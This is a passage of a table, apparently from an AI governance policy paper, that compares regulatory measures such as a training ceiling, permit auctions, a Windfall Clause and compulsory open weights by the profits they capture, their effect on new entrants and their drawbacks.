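| Common ceiling | The protected lead, then high prices | Yes | More firms able to break the freeze |
| Coverage of internal models | The hidden lead | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Expiry date | Later years of profit under a stop on all training, but not under a ceiling | Not by itself | The freeze may end before the danger does |
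| Independent regulator | Gains from favourable rules | No | Hard to recruit enough experts |
| Permit auction | Much of the value of new training rights | No | The highest bidder may not be the safest |
| Reserved permits | One or more training rights | Yes, a known number | Pressure to approve weak applicants |
| Excess-profits tax | Part of all extra profit | No | Hard to define normal profit |
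| Windfall Clause | Almost nothing at current profits | No | Depends on firms agreeing to it |
| Equal access to models | Power over firms that build on the models | Few | A safety exception that incumbents could misuse |
| Public computing and testing | Nothing directly | Yes, under a ceiling | Expensive, but easy to monitor |
| Limits on acquisitions and exclusive contracts | Cheap takeovers and control of chips | Some | Weights of failed firms, and chips, may reach careless users |
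| Compulsory open weights | Nearly all profit from selling access to models | Yes, without limit | Nobody can undo a release |
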